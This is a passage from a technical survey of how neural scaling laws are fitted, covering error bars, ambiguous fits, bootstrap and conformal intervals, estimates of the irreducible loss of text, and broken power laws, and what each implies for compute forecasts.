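The early stop also made the error bars much too narrow. When Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the law to resampled data to measure the uncertainty, the optimizer stopped close to its starting point each time, so the estimates hardly differed. The best model size grows as compute raised to the power β/(α+β), and they gave this exponent an interval from 0.454 to 0.455. The later refit, which used 240 runs, has a standard error of 0.018, so its 80 percent interval is about 0.05 wide, 50 times the width of the published one. Standard errors shrink with the square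 root of the number of runs, so matching the published interval would take 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000, whereas Hoffmann's team had trained somewhat more than 400.

A wrong fit can lead to expensive mistakes far below 10³⁵ FLOP. At Chinchilla's scale, Hoffmann's constants imply an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the paper's two other methods give about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The refit also gives about 20, which is good evidence that it is the better fit. But for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, its plausible ratios range from 4 to 40.

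Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of the refit because the formula could not fit them well. These runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and losses up to 70 percent above those of other models with similar compute. Including them raises β from 0.366 to 0.452 and its standard error from 0.02 to 0.05. With those constants, the requirement in the worked example falls from 2.8 × 10³² to about 1.3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Excluding the runs is reasonable, since no developer would train a large model on so little text, but it raises the forecast about twentyfold.

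### Fits that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

Even when an optimizer reaches the minimum, many other sets of constants fit almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call this the Rashomon effect, a term from the statistician Leo Breiman. They generated ten artificial losses between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP with 2 percent noise, then fitted a power law with a floor from two different starting points. The scores of the two fits differed by less than 0.12 percent. At 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 300 times the largest run, the compute predicted to reach the same loss was 74.6 times as high on one curve as on the other.

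With ordinary noise, an even wider range of curves would fit acceptably. In a least-squares fit of three constants to ten points, moving one constant by its standard error and readjusting the others raises the score by about 14 percent. By that standard, two fits whose scores are within 0.12 percent of each other are indistinguishable.

Mlodozeniec and Frei designed this example to be ambiguous. The artificial losses follow one power law up to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and a gentler one above it, with no floor. Every fit within 1 percent of the best score predicts a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, but the formula that generated the data gives about 0.045. The fitted law cannot switch to a gentler power law, so it accounts for the bend with a nonzero floor. The range of near-equal fits therefore measures how loosely the data constrain one chosen formula, and the true loss can lie outside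 that range.

The effect also appears in real training runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei used Hoffmann's method, with 3,125 starting points, to fit each of four published ladders: 123 of Hoffmann's runs, 133 from Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, 149 from Apple researchers and 81 from an open project called Delphi. They then searched for other constants that scored at least as well, and compared the highest and lowest predictions from these constants at 300 times the ladder's largest compute, with 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed for the same loss differed by a factor of 14 on the narrowest ladder and 146 on the widest.

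Part of this spread comes from poor optimization. The original fits were between 2 and 180 percent worse than the true minimum, so many alternatives can match or beat them. Denser grids of starting points usually narrowed the range, but on the Llama 3 ladder a grid of only 32 points produced a better fit than the grid of 3,125. However, Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for the extreme predictions with a local search, which can miss some, so the full range is at least as wide as the one they found. An extrapolation of 300 times reaches 2.5 orders of magnitude beyond the data, less than a fifth of the distance from Hoffmann's largest fixed budget to 10³⁵ FLOP.

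### Certified bounds

To find out how good a fit really is, Mlodozeniec and Frei use a method called branch and bound, which rules out whole regions of constants at once. They first rewrite the law so that raising any constant can only raise its predictions for the measured runs. For a single power law in x, the new form is

L = E + c·r^t, with c = A·x_min^(−α), r = e^(−α) and t = log(x/x_min),

where x_min is the smallest scale on the ladder.

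The algorithm tests a box of constants at a time, such as all combinations with E between 1.7 and 1.8 and c and r in similar ranges. Within the box, the predicted loss for each run is smallest at the lowest corner and largest at the highest. If these predictions are 2.1 and 2.3 nats for a run whose measured loss is 2.4, every fit in the box misses that run by at least log(2.4/2.3), or 0.043. Adding up these minimum misses across runs gives a score that no fit in the box can beat. If some fit elsewhere already has a better score, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the test on each half, until no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance.

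A second search uses the same boxes to find the highest and lowest predictions at a larger scale among all fits within that tolerance. In the artificial example, which has three constants, finding each end of the range took under a minute. The computation needed grows exponentially with the number of constants. Certifying ranges with Hoffmann's five constants required more computation than Mlodozeniec and Frei had available, so they used a local search on the real ladders. They could still certify the best score for those ladders, which showed how far the original fits fell short. The guarantee covers only the chosen formula, the chosen range of constants and one set of measured losses, which would differ if the same models were trained again with different random seeds.

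### Tuning errors and samples of runs

The calculations so far treat each measured loss as the best attainable at its scale, apart from random noise. Bad tuning, such as a poorly chosen learning rate, can only make the loss higher than that, which is why Lourie and colleagues needed 256 configurations per scale to get an accurate law. Small models are the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 percent of randomly chosen configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

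The number of random-search trials needed to get close to the best loss depends on how many training options separately affect the loss near that point. Lourie and colleagues calculate that if random search needs 100 trials to get within a certain distance of the best loss when two options matter, it needs about 14 when one matters and 858 when three do. In their experiments, the effective number of options fell toward one as models grew, so using the same number of trials at every size tends to leave small models further from their best loss.

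How much harm this does depends on where a run sits on the ladder. The least-squares forecast is a weighted sum of the measured log losses, and Lourie and colleagues give the weight of run j as

h_j = 1/n + (x* − x̄)(x_j − x̄)/Sxx.

For the five runs and a target of 10³⁵ FLOP, the weights from smallest run to largest are −2.8, −1.3, 0.2, 1.7 and 3.2. The forecast therefore more than triples an error in the largest run but almost removes one in the middle run. If bad tuning leaves the smallest run's reducible loss 12 percent too high, or 0.05 in log₁₀, the forecast drops by 0.14 in log₁₀ and the estimated compute requirement is about six times too low. This tuning error is too small to stand out on a plot, but it distorts the forecast more than all the random noise in the known-floor example.

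Even with good tuning, the floor remains uncertain. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to independent samples, each with 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed closely near the data but diverged farther from it, because the estimated floors varied widely from sample to sample. Estimates of the floor become reliable only once the loss begins to level off. *Practical Scaling Laws* finds that the floor is the hardest constant to identify because it shows clearly only when model size, unique data and training length are all large, and those runs cost the most.

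An error in the floor can reverse a practical conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared putting normalization layers, which keep the signals inside a network at a steady size, before each block of the network (pre-norm) with putting them after it (post-norm). When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the curves implied that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at scales beyond those tested, but when they fitted a shared floor to the same runs, pre-norm stayed ahead. They favor pre-norm because it did better near the data and was easier to tune. An earlier experimental study had given mixed results, and the field settled on pre-norm only after a theoretical analysis supported it.

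### Bootstrap intervals

Papers on scaling laws usually estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap. Researchers draw a new set of runs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and refit the law. They do this hundreds or thousands of times and report the range that contains, say, 90 percent of the results. This range measures how much the fit depends on which runs happened to be in the sample, but it leaves out several other sources of error.

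As *Practical Scaling Laws* points out, the interval covers the spread of the fitted curve but not the scatter of a new run around that curve. This omission is minor for a long extrapolation. In the five-run example, including the scatter would add only 1 to the 22.7 under the square root. More seriously, the interval leaves out any error in the choice of formula, because every refit uses the same one. Adding runs narrows the interval even when the formula is wrong, so a large ladder can produce a wrong forecast with a very narrow interval.

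Resampling also misses errors common to all the runs. If every small model is badly tuned, the small models in every resample will be badly tuned too. *M3* has only one loss for each combination of model size and data, and it states that its intervals therefore omit the variation between repeated training runs. The intervals are also conditional on the chosen grid and formula.

Some versions of the procedure give intervals that are too narrow by construction. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) refits its law 100 times, each time to a random 90 percent of the runs drawn without replacement, and reports narrow intervals as a sign of stability. But any two such subsets share at least 80 percent of the runs, so their results must be similar. For a simple average, the spread across 90 percent subsets is only a third of the true standard error, because √(0.1/0.9) = 1/3. The same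 holds approximately for smooth fits to many runs, so intervals from this method should be about three times as wide. All 100 refits also recommended the same model designs. This shows that no small group of runs decided the choice, but it is weak evidence that another set of training runs would lead to the same design.

### Conformal intervals

*Practical Scaling Laws* proposes conformal prediction, which bases the interval on the law's past errors. To predict runs that need more compute, researchers sort the runs in the ladder by compute, fit the law to the lowest 40 percent and record its error on each of the others. They repeat this with the cutoff raised by 5 percentage points each time, stopping once it passes 85 percent. The pooled errors determine the interval. If 90 percent of them lie between a prediction 2 percent too low and one 1 percent too high, the interval for a new run extends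 from 1 percent below the prediction to 2 percent above it. Because these errors come from real runs outside the fit, they include the effects of noise and of a formula that is slightly wrong.

The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the new run's error is equally likely to take any rank among the recorded errors. This is plausible for a run slightly larger than those in the ladder. In one test in *Practical Scaling Laws*, the predicted losses were close to the measured ones for seven large models with 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of any run in the fit. The assumption fails for a distant target, because errors grow with distance and the recorded ones all come from within the ladder. Hoffmann's fixed budgets span 2.7 orders of magnitude, so they contain no example of an error 13.5 orders of magnitude beyond the largest budget. A forecast at that distance needs a further assumption,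 such as a prior over the curve's possible shapes.

Even if the errors did not grow, such an interval would be too wide for the Direct Approach. One percent of a total loss of 1.82 nats is 0.018 nats, four times the reducible loss of 0.0045 nats that the worked example has to reach. With an error that large, a model on the refitted curve might miss the target however much compute it used, so the interval would put no upper limit on the compute required.

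## Estimating the irreducible loss

Published estimates of the irreducible loss range from 1.8 nats per token to almost zero. Some of this spread comes from differences in text and units, and some arises because papers use the same symbol, E, for three different quantities.

### Three meanings of E

E can stand for the entropy of the text source, which is the loss of a predictor that knew the true probability of every next token. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that a model's loss on a word cannot show how much of it is entropy and how much is the model's error. A loss of 0.69 nats means the model gave the word a probability of one half. Writers may choose evenly between two words there, in which case the loss is all entropy, or they may all choose this word, in which case it is all error. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about what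 people would write, for example from asking many of them to continue the same text.

E can also stand for the lowest loss that one kind of model could reach at unlimited size, given its context length and training data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fit loss against model size with the amount of data held fixed, and against data with model size held fixed. The constant in each fit depends on the value of the fixed variable. With the constants from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the loss of ever-larger models trained on the same 300 billion tokens would approach 1.95 nats, which is the floor of 1.82 plus a penalty of 0.13 for limited data.

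The number that papers report as E is usually the output of a fitting algorithm applied to a particular set of runs, as Mlodozeniec and Frei formalize it, rather than either of the quantities above. It changes with the formula, the optimizer and the runs. Over half of the papers surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) describe their fitting procedure incompletely or not at all, so readers often can't tell how much of a reported E comes from the procedure.

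In a simple enough setting, the loss that a learner approaches with more data equals the entropy of the source. Barkeshli and colleagues train small transformers on random walks, in which each token is a point on a graph and the next token is a random neighbor. One of their graphs has 8,192 points and 53,292 connections, so a point has 13 neighbors on average and the entropy is about 2.6 nats per step. Longer context doesn't improve predictions, because the next token depends only on the current point. A learner that counts how often each step occurs has an expected loss of E + B/D plus smaller terms after D tokens, where E is exactly the entropy of the walk. Researchers can therefore check a fitted E against the true entropy, which they can't do for human text because nobody knows the true probabilities.

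### Tokens, bytes and context

A loss in nats per token depends on how the tokenizer cuts up the text. Longer tokens carry more information each, so the loss per token is higher even if the model predicts the text equally well. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes removes most of this effect:

bits per byte = (nats per token) / (0.693 × bytes per token).

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, scored several families of public models on the same 96 web passages. Tokens averaged 4.70 bytes for the Pythia family and 4.92 for Delphi. At 4.70 bytes per token, the refit's floor of 1.817 nats per token is 1.817/(0.693 × 4.70), or 0.558 bits per byte. At 4.92 bytes per token, the same floor would be 1.904 nats per token. The difference of 0.087 nats comes entirely from the tokenizer and is larger than Chinchilla's whole size penalty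 of 0.081. Hoffmann's models used yet another tokenizer and mix of text, so this conversion of their floor to bytes is only approximate.

Knowing more of the preceding text can only lower the entropy of the next token, meaning the average uncertainty about it, or leave it unchanged. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) cites information-theoretic studies in which this entropy falls as T^(β−1), where T is the length of the context and β is about 0.88. Doubling the context would then remove 8 percent of the entropy, or about 0.15 nats from a floor of 1.82.

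If that decline never slowed, the entropy would approach zero as the context grew. But the 2016 study by Takahira and colleagues that produced the exponent also concluded, from corpora in six languages, that the limit is positive. The gain from each doubling must therefore shrink eventually.

Context length also affects the Direct Approach, which treats the fitted floor as the entropy of human text. A judge who reads a whole paper can notice that its conclusion contradicts its introduction, but a model with a short context window cannot reliably avoid such contradictions. If the lowest loss the model can reach is more than 0.0045 nats above the entropy given the full preceding text, no amount of compute will reach the target in the earlier worked example.

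### Estimates from people and from models

In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess English text one letter at a time. From the number of guesses they needed, he calculated that the entropy of a letter, given the 100 before it, lies between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits. His alphabet was the 26 letters and the space.

Most recent estimates come from curves fitted to model losses. Hoffmann's fit gave 1.69 nats per token, close to the 1.7 that Kaplan and colleagues had guessed. The agreement means little, since the two teams used different text and tokenizers. The refit, which used nearly the same training runs as Hoffmann's, also moved the estimate to 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03, a change of about four standard errors.

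Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the floor for recent web text from five model families, assuming that the families share a floor but have their own scaling constants. The best-fitting floor was 0.317 nats per byte. To measure the uncertainty, they set the floor to other values, refitted the loss constants each time, and kept every floor that raised the squared error by no more than about 26 percent. This gave a range of 0.260 to 0.352 nats per byte, or 18 percent below the best fit to 11 percent above it. The range doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of formula or the sample of text.

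Measured losses can rule out high values for the floor, because a model's average loss on text it has not seen cannot be lower than the text's entropy given the same context, apart from sampling error. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base reached 0.334 nats per byte on the recent passages, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues capped the range at that value. A model's loss can fall below the entropy of a passage it has memorized, so they reduced the risk of memorization by taking the passages from an August 2026 web crawl and requiring the text to include a date from that summer.

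The same check shows that models can score below a fitted floor. For C4, a collection of web text from 2019, an earlier fit put the floor at 0.437 nats per byte, but DeepSeek-V3-Base has since reached 0.430 and GLM-4.5-Base 0.417. Memorization may explain part of this, since C4 is old enough for copies of its pages to appear in later training data. The new estimate of the floor is 0.385.

Another estimate covers predictions from at most 512 bytes of context, about 110 tokens. The fitted floor is 0.593 bits per byte, and the best model tested, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. If that floor is right, Kimi-K2-Base still has a reducible loss of about 0.14 nats per token, nearly as much as Hoffmann's formula gives for Chinchilla with the refitted constants. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base does worse here, at 0.682, although it beats Kimi-K2-Base on the recent passages with longer context. So a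 measured loss is an upper bound on the entropy only for the text and context length used in that test.

Two other studies show how much the estimate depends on the formula. Ferbach and colleagues fitted first one power law and then two to models trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared two formulas on models trained on program code. The table's conversions from nats per token are approximate because they assume 4.70 bytes per token.

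| Source | Text and method | Estimate as reported | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | English letters, 100 letters of context; human guesses | 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Mixed text; fit with one floor | 1.69 nats per token | About 0.52 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Refit to 240 of the same runs | 1.82 ± 0.03 nats per token | About 0.56 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | 512 bytes of context; extrapolation from public models | 0.593 bits per byte (best model 0.638) | 0.593 |
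| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | C4, up to 1,024 tokens; joint fit | 0.385 nats per byte (best model 0.417) | 0.56 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Recent web text, up to 1,024 tokens; joint fit | 0.317 nats per byte (best model 0.334) | 0.46 |
| Ferbach and colleagues | FineWeb; one power law and a floor | 1.042 nats per token | About 0.32 |
| Ferbach and colleagues | FineWeb; two power laws and a floor | 0.106 nats per token | About 0.03 |
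| Luo and colleagues | Code; Hoffmann's formula | 0.219 nats per token | |
| Luo and colleagues | Code; Farseer formula | 0.0000008 nats per token | |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss on recent web text is 0.48 bits per byte, which is below Shannon's lower bound. The two results are consistent because the model could use thousands of letters of context instead of 100, and web pages contain more stock phrases than the prose Shannon used.

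### The case for a limit near zero

The lowest figure in the table comes from the Farseer law, a more flexible alternative to Hoffmann's formula:

L(N, D) = exp(s·N^q + S) + exp(B·N^b + Q)·D^(−exp(A·N^a + E)).

The letters here are new fitted constants, and this E is not a floor. The first term replaces both the floor and the size penalty, and the exponent on D depends on model size. Luo and colleagues fitted the law to 117 code models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters. In their fit, the first term is about 0.20 nats at 2.3 billion parameters, 0.06 at 100 billion and 0.01 at a trillion. The total loss approaches 8 × 10⁻⁷ nats, whereas Hoffmann's formula, fitted to the same runs, levels off at 0.219.

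Farseer fits these data somewhat better, with an average error of 0.82 percent, compared with 1.03 percent for Hoffmann's formula. On three further models trained with more compute, Farseer's errors were between 0.1 and 1.0 percent, while Hoffmann's formula predicted losses 1.7 to 3.5 percent too high. But these three runs used only about twice the compute of the biggest run in the fit. Far beyond that, the formulas disagree widely. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of code, Farseer predicts a loss of about 0.075 nats, and Hoffmann's formula predicts about 0.23.

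Luo and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. A model with a context of 4,096 tokens predicts the last token from the 4,095 before it. A sequence that long almost never occurs twice in a real corpus, so only one token ever follows it. That token's observed frequency is 100 percent, so the entropy calculated from it is zero. They conclude that the entropy of any finite corpus tends toward zero as the context grows, but accept that an idealized, unlimited source of text may have a positive entropy.

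The argument applies to recalling a corpus that the model has already seen. In a record of a trillion fair coin flips, almost every run of 100 flips is unique, so the same calculation gives an entropy of zero, but the next flip still carries one bit. Scaling laws usually concern loss on new text, and Luo and colleagues themselves measured it on a private codebase that they had checked for overlap with the training data.

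Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines the floor as H(Y | X), the entropy of the output Y given the input X that the model can see. More parameters can't lower this floor because, by the data processing inequality, no computation on X can add information about Y that X lacks. Adding relevant context to the input, such as the rest of a codebase or the user's preferences, can lower it, but some uncertainty will remain where the choice is a matter of taste. Majumdar notes that uncertainty remains even for code with a complete specification. Many programs meet the same specification with different variable names, formatting or algorithms, so the tokens stay uncertain even though a perfect model could always write a program that works.

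The fitted Farseer law also has an implausible limit. As N grows, its exponent on D shrinks to zero, so the loss approaches 8 × 10⁻⁷ nats whether the model trains on a thousand tokens or a trillion. The law therefore implies that a large enough model would predict an unseen private codebase almost perfectly after training on hardly any code. The fit is good evidence that Hoffmann's formula flattens too early on these data, but weak evidence about the limiting loss.

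### Leaving out the floor

A researcher who distrusts all these estimates might fit a power law with no floor. This also changes forecasts substantially, because the exponent is then fitted to the whole loss. Barkeshli and colleagues find that omitting the floor can make the fitted exponent too small by more than a factor of two.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report these average losses for Pythia models on recent web text, in nats per byte: 0.915 at 14 million parameters, 0.823 at 31 million, 0.755 at 70 million, 0.658 at 162 million and 0.588 at 405 million. Fitting a straight line to log loss against log parameter count gives an exponent of 0.13. Subtracting the estimated floor of 0.317 from each loss before fitting raises the exponent to 0.24. Across the range of floors that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues retain, the exponent varies from 0.21 to 0.25.

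The five models' losses are not enough to show which fit is better. The fit without a floor has a slightly smaller average error on them, about 1.0 percent compared with 1.5 percent for the fit with a floor. At the larger size of 6.9 billion parameters, the fit without a floor predicts 0.404 nats per byte and the fit with a floor predicts 0.458. Two Pythia models of that size averaged 0.492, which is closer to the second prediction.

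The comparison is rough because those two models come from an earlier release trained on deduplicated data, but both predictions were too low, and the error without a floor was more than twice the error with one. Part of the remaining error arises because all the main Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens, so their losses approach the entropy plus a data penalty that larger models cannot remove. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fit ten Pythia sizes up to 12 billion parameters with the same floor, the exponent falls to 0.19.

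### The floor at very large scales

Within the ladder, the predicted loss is roughly right even if the estimated floor, E, is wrong, because the curve is fitted to measured losses there. Far above the ladder, the power-law term is nearly zero and the predicted loss is almost equal to E, so any error in E produces a nearly equal error in the forecast.

Hoffmann's original curve and the refit show this at scales that developers have already reached. Hoffmann's curve falls below the refit's floor when its reducible loss equals the gap between the two floors, 1.8172 − 1.6934 = 0.1238 nats. With K ≈ 1,075 and γ ≈ 0.155, this happens at

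C = (1,075/0.1238)^(1/0.155) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Moving the refit's floor up or down by one standard error puts the crossing between about 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, Hoffmann's curve predicts a loss of 1.77 nats and the refit predicts 1.86. The refit also implies that no model could reach 1.77 on Hoffmann's text at any scale. Grok 4's actual loss wouldn't show which prediction is right, because xAI trained it on different data with a different tokenizer.

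The refit's standard error of 0.03 nats also matters more as compute grows. It is about 7 percent of the reducible loss at the top of Hoffmann's fixed budgets, 21 percent at 10²⁴ FLOP and 48 percent at 10²⁶, and it equals the entire reducible loss at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The standard error is nearly seven times the Direct Approach's target of 0.0045 nats.

Suppose a future model reaches 1.8217 nats, the total loss that the refit associates with that target, but the true entropy is 0.03 nats below the fitted floor. The model's real divergence from human text is then 0.0345 nats per token, and a judge with a slowdown of 53 would identify it after about 2,700 tokens instead of 21,000. If the true entropy is 0.03 nats above the fitted floor, no model could reach 1.8217 nats.

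Other conclusions about large models are just as sensitive to the irreducible loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate the size at which averaging the predictions of two Pythia models would outperform a single model with twice the parameters trained on the same data. Varying only the irreducible loss within its retained range changes this estimate from about 3 × 10¹² to 1.6 × 10¹⁵ parameters per model, a factor of more than 500.

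### A floor or a slower power law

Even a precise fit cannot establish whether the constant part of the loss is truly constant. Some of it may belong to a second power law that falls too slowly to detect over the measured range.

Ferbach and colleagues encountered this when they compared optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. They trained models of 46 million to 2.6 billion parameters on about 4 × 10¹⁶ to 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. When they fitted one power law plus a floor, the floor was 1.042 nats per token. They then used

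L(C) = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f),

which has two power laws and a floor a shared by all the optimizers. The fitted floor fell to 0.106. A loss of 1.042 nats means that an ideal predictor gives the true token a probability of 35 percent, as a geometric mean. At 0.106 nats it would be 90 percent, which is hard to believe of human text. The second figure is therefore a poor estimate of entropy, but it shows that the data do not fix the first one either. Over more than four orders of magnitude of compute, most of the apparent floor could be a slowly falling term.

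The refit's curve can illustrate how close the two descriptions are. The table compares its predictions with those of a curve that has no floor:

L(C) = 2.035·(C/10²⁰)^(−0.010) + 0.518·(C/10²⁰)^(−0.2094).

The constants of this second curve are chosen to match the refit's curve at 10¹⁸, 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP.

| Compute (FLOP) | One power law and a floor (nats) | Two power laws, no floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
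| 10¹⁸ | 3.490 | 3.490 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.927 | 2.922 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.553 | 2.553 |
| 10²¹ | 2.306 | 2.309 |
| 10²² | 2.141 | 2.141 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.960 | 1.931 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.880 | 1.801 |
| 10³⁰ | 1.829 | 1.621 |
| 10³⁵ | 1.819 | 1.441 |

At the five scales up to 10²² FLOP, the curves differ by at most 0.005 nats, half the precision of the losses that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered from Hoffmann's plot. They differ by 0.08 nats at 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than the refit's reducible loss at that scale, and by 0.38 nats at 10³⁵ FLOP.

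The second curve predicts lower losses, but it doesn't make the Direct Approach's target easier to reach. The target is a distance from the true entropy, and anything learnable in the slow term adds to that distance. With an exponent of 0.010, halving the slow term would take 10³⁰ times as much compute. If even a small part of the supposed floor is such a learnable term, the compute requirement calculated from the first curve is far too low.

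Slow terms of this kind do occur. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studies networks that compress and reconstruct the internal activations of a language model. A large enough autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly, so the researchers expected no floor, but the fit was substantially worse without one. They don't fully understand why. They hypothesize that the activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that the less structured ones improve more slowly with scale. On random noise, the exponent was only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on activations from the small language model GPT-2. Making the autoencoder ten times larger would remove 45 percent of the error at the higher exponent but only 9 percent at the lower one, so the slower term is easy to mistake for a constant over a short range.

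In language models, too, part of the reducible loss shrinks more slowly than the rest. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took models that differ mainly in their random seeds, averaged the logarithms of their predicted probabilities, and rescaled the result so that the probabilities summed to one. The combined prediction has a lower loss than the individual models do on average, and the difference measures how much the models disagree. This disagreement is entirely part of the reducible loss. As the public models grow, it falls with an exponent of 0.12 to 0.20, while the rest falls with an exponent of 0.24 to 0.33. For Delphi models with 9.7 billion parameters, the disagreement still accounts for about 0.08 nats per token, 18 times the Direct Approach's target.

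If both parts follow their own power laws, the total reducible loss cannot follow a single one, and the part that falls more slowly will dominate at large scale. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether two power laws predict the losses of held-out model sizes better than one does, and found no consistent advantage for either. For Pythia, the typical errors were 0.0085 nats per byte with two power laws and 0.0075 with one. They conclude that choosing between the two will require families of larger models, at sizes where the predictions clearly differ.

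## Breaks and bends in fitted curves

A loss made up of two power laws bends gradually on a log-log plot. Researchers call any such change of exponent, gradual or sharp, a break. Breaks matter for long extrapolations because anyone who extends a straight line past the last measured point assumes that none occur beyond it.

### The broken power law

In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero, Gupta and colleagues adapted a formula common in astrophysics that lets the exponent change any number of times:

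y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ).

Here y is the loss or another measure of performance, x is compute, data or model size, and the product has one factor for each break. Without breaks, the formula is the familiar power law with a floor. With one break it becomes

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f).

The constant a is the floor, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the exponent before the break, which lies at x = d. Far below d, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and only the first power law applies. Far above d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(1/f), and raising it to the power −c₁·f gives (x/d)^(−c₁). The exponent after the break is therefore c₀ + c₁. The constant f affects only the transition, which becomes more gradual as f increases.

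For example, let x be compute in units of 10²⁰ FLOP, with a = 1.8, b = 1, c₀ = 0.2, c₁ = −0.1 and d = 1,000. The exponent then falls from 0.2 to 0.1 around 10²³ FLOP. Increasing compute tenfold cuts the reducible loss by 37 percent well before the break and by 21 percent well after it. The table gives the reducible loss in nats for three values of f.

| Compute (FLOP) | No break | f = 0.1 | f = 1 | f = 3 |
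|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.029 |
| 10²¹ | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.632 | 0.669 |
| 10²² | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.402 | 0.446 |
| 10²³ | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.269 | 0.309 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.158 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.224 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.100 | 0.158 | 0.159 | 0.168 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.063 | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.130 |

Suppose a scaling ladder stops at 10²² FLOP. With f = 0.1, the loss there differs from the unbroken curve by about one part in a trillion, but at 10²⁶ FLOP the reducible loss is twice what the unbroken curve predicts.

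### How close the data must come to a sharp break

Caballero and colleagues measured this limit by training one-block transformers to add four-digit numbers. They used between 144 and 1,008 training examples and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each training-set size. At about 415 examples, the curve changes from one power law to a much steeper one. The broken power law predicted the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the number at the break.

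Noise in the measurements explains part of that distance. Replacing the measured points with points calculated from the fitted formula removes the noise, as if infinitely many runs had been averaged. Even then, the fit needed points from at least 415 examples. This second test is an ideal case for the method, since the formula is exactly right by construction and the data contain no errors.

A sufficiently sharp break far beyond the data therefore cannot be predicted from the data. It has no detectable effect on the measured points, so every combination of position, size and sharpness fits them equally well. A sharp break at 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, would not show in Hoffmann's runs but could greatly change a compute requirement. If the refitted curve of Besiroglu and colleagues holds up to that point and its exponent of 0.178 then falls by half, the requirement in the worked example of the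 Direct Approach rises from 2.8 × 10³² to about 8 × 10³⁸ FLOP. If the exponent rises by half instead, the requirement drops to about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Runs below a sharp break often add nothing to a forecast above it, and Caballero and colleagues suggest that researchers consider dropping these smaller runs. To choose the cutoff and the number of breaks, they set aside the few largest runs available and keep the fit that best predicts them. This procedure can find a break within the measured range but not beyond it.

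### Smooth breaks and sums of power laws

A smooth break also changes the curve at smaller scales, and this change shrinks by a factor of about 10^(1/f) with each order of magnitude further below the break. That factor is 10 for f = 1 and 2.2 for f = 3. In the table, the curve with f = 1 is 1 percent above the unbroken curve at 10²² FLOP, less than the 2.3 percent noise in the earlier five-run example.

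With f = 3, the gap between the broken and unbroken curves at 10²² FLOP is 12 percent, but researchers never see the unbroken curve, so they can only check whether their own points lie on a line. The middle of the three points up to 10²² FLOP is just 1.3 percent below the line through the other two, and setting the floor 0.09 nats too high would put all three exactly on a line. Extending that line to 10²⁶ FLOP gives a reducible loss of 0.084 nats, whereas the true value is 0.130. Researchers could therefore detect a smooth break in principle, but only with a ladder that is unusually precise or long compared with the transition.

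*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to several inputs that vary together, such as model size, training steps and learning rate. On logarithmic axes, each regime is a flat surface, and where the break between two regimes falls depends on a combination of the inputs. The amount of data can change the model size at which a break occurs, so a series of training runs that varies only one input may miss it.

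Caballero and colleagues trained small networks to work out whether the number of ones among four hidden bits, out of 40, is odd or even. The networks showed no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. The formula predicted the later improvement, but only when it was fitted to runs that came close enough to each break. This condition also held for simulated data without noise.

The 2026 paper also shows that a sum of two power laws is a special case of the one-break formula, in which the two exponents determine the sharpness. If the exponents are p and q, with p larger, then f = 1/(p − q). For exponents of 0.2 and 0.1, f is 10, and the middle 80 percent of the change in exponent spans 19 orders of magnitude. Such a sum can only bend toward slower improvement, because the term that falls more slowly eventually dominates. A sharp break, or one that speeds up improvement, must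 therefore have a cause other than the loss being a sum of power laws.
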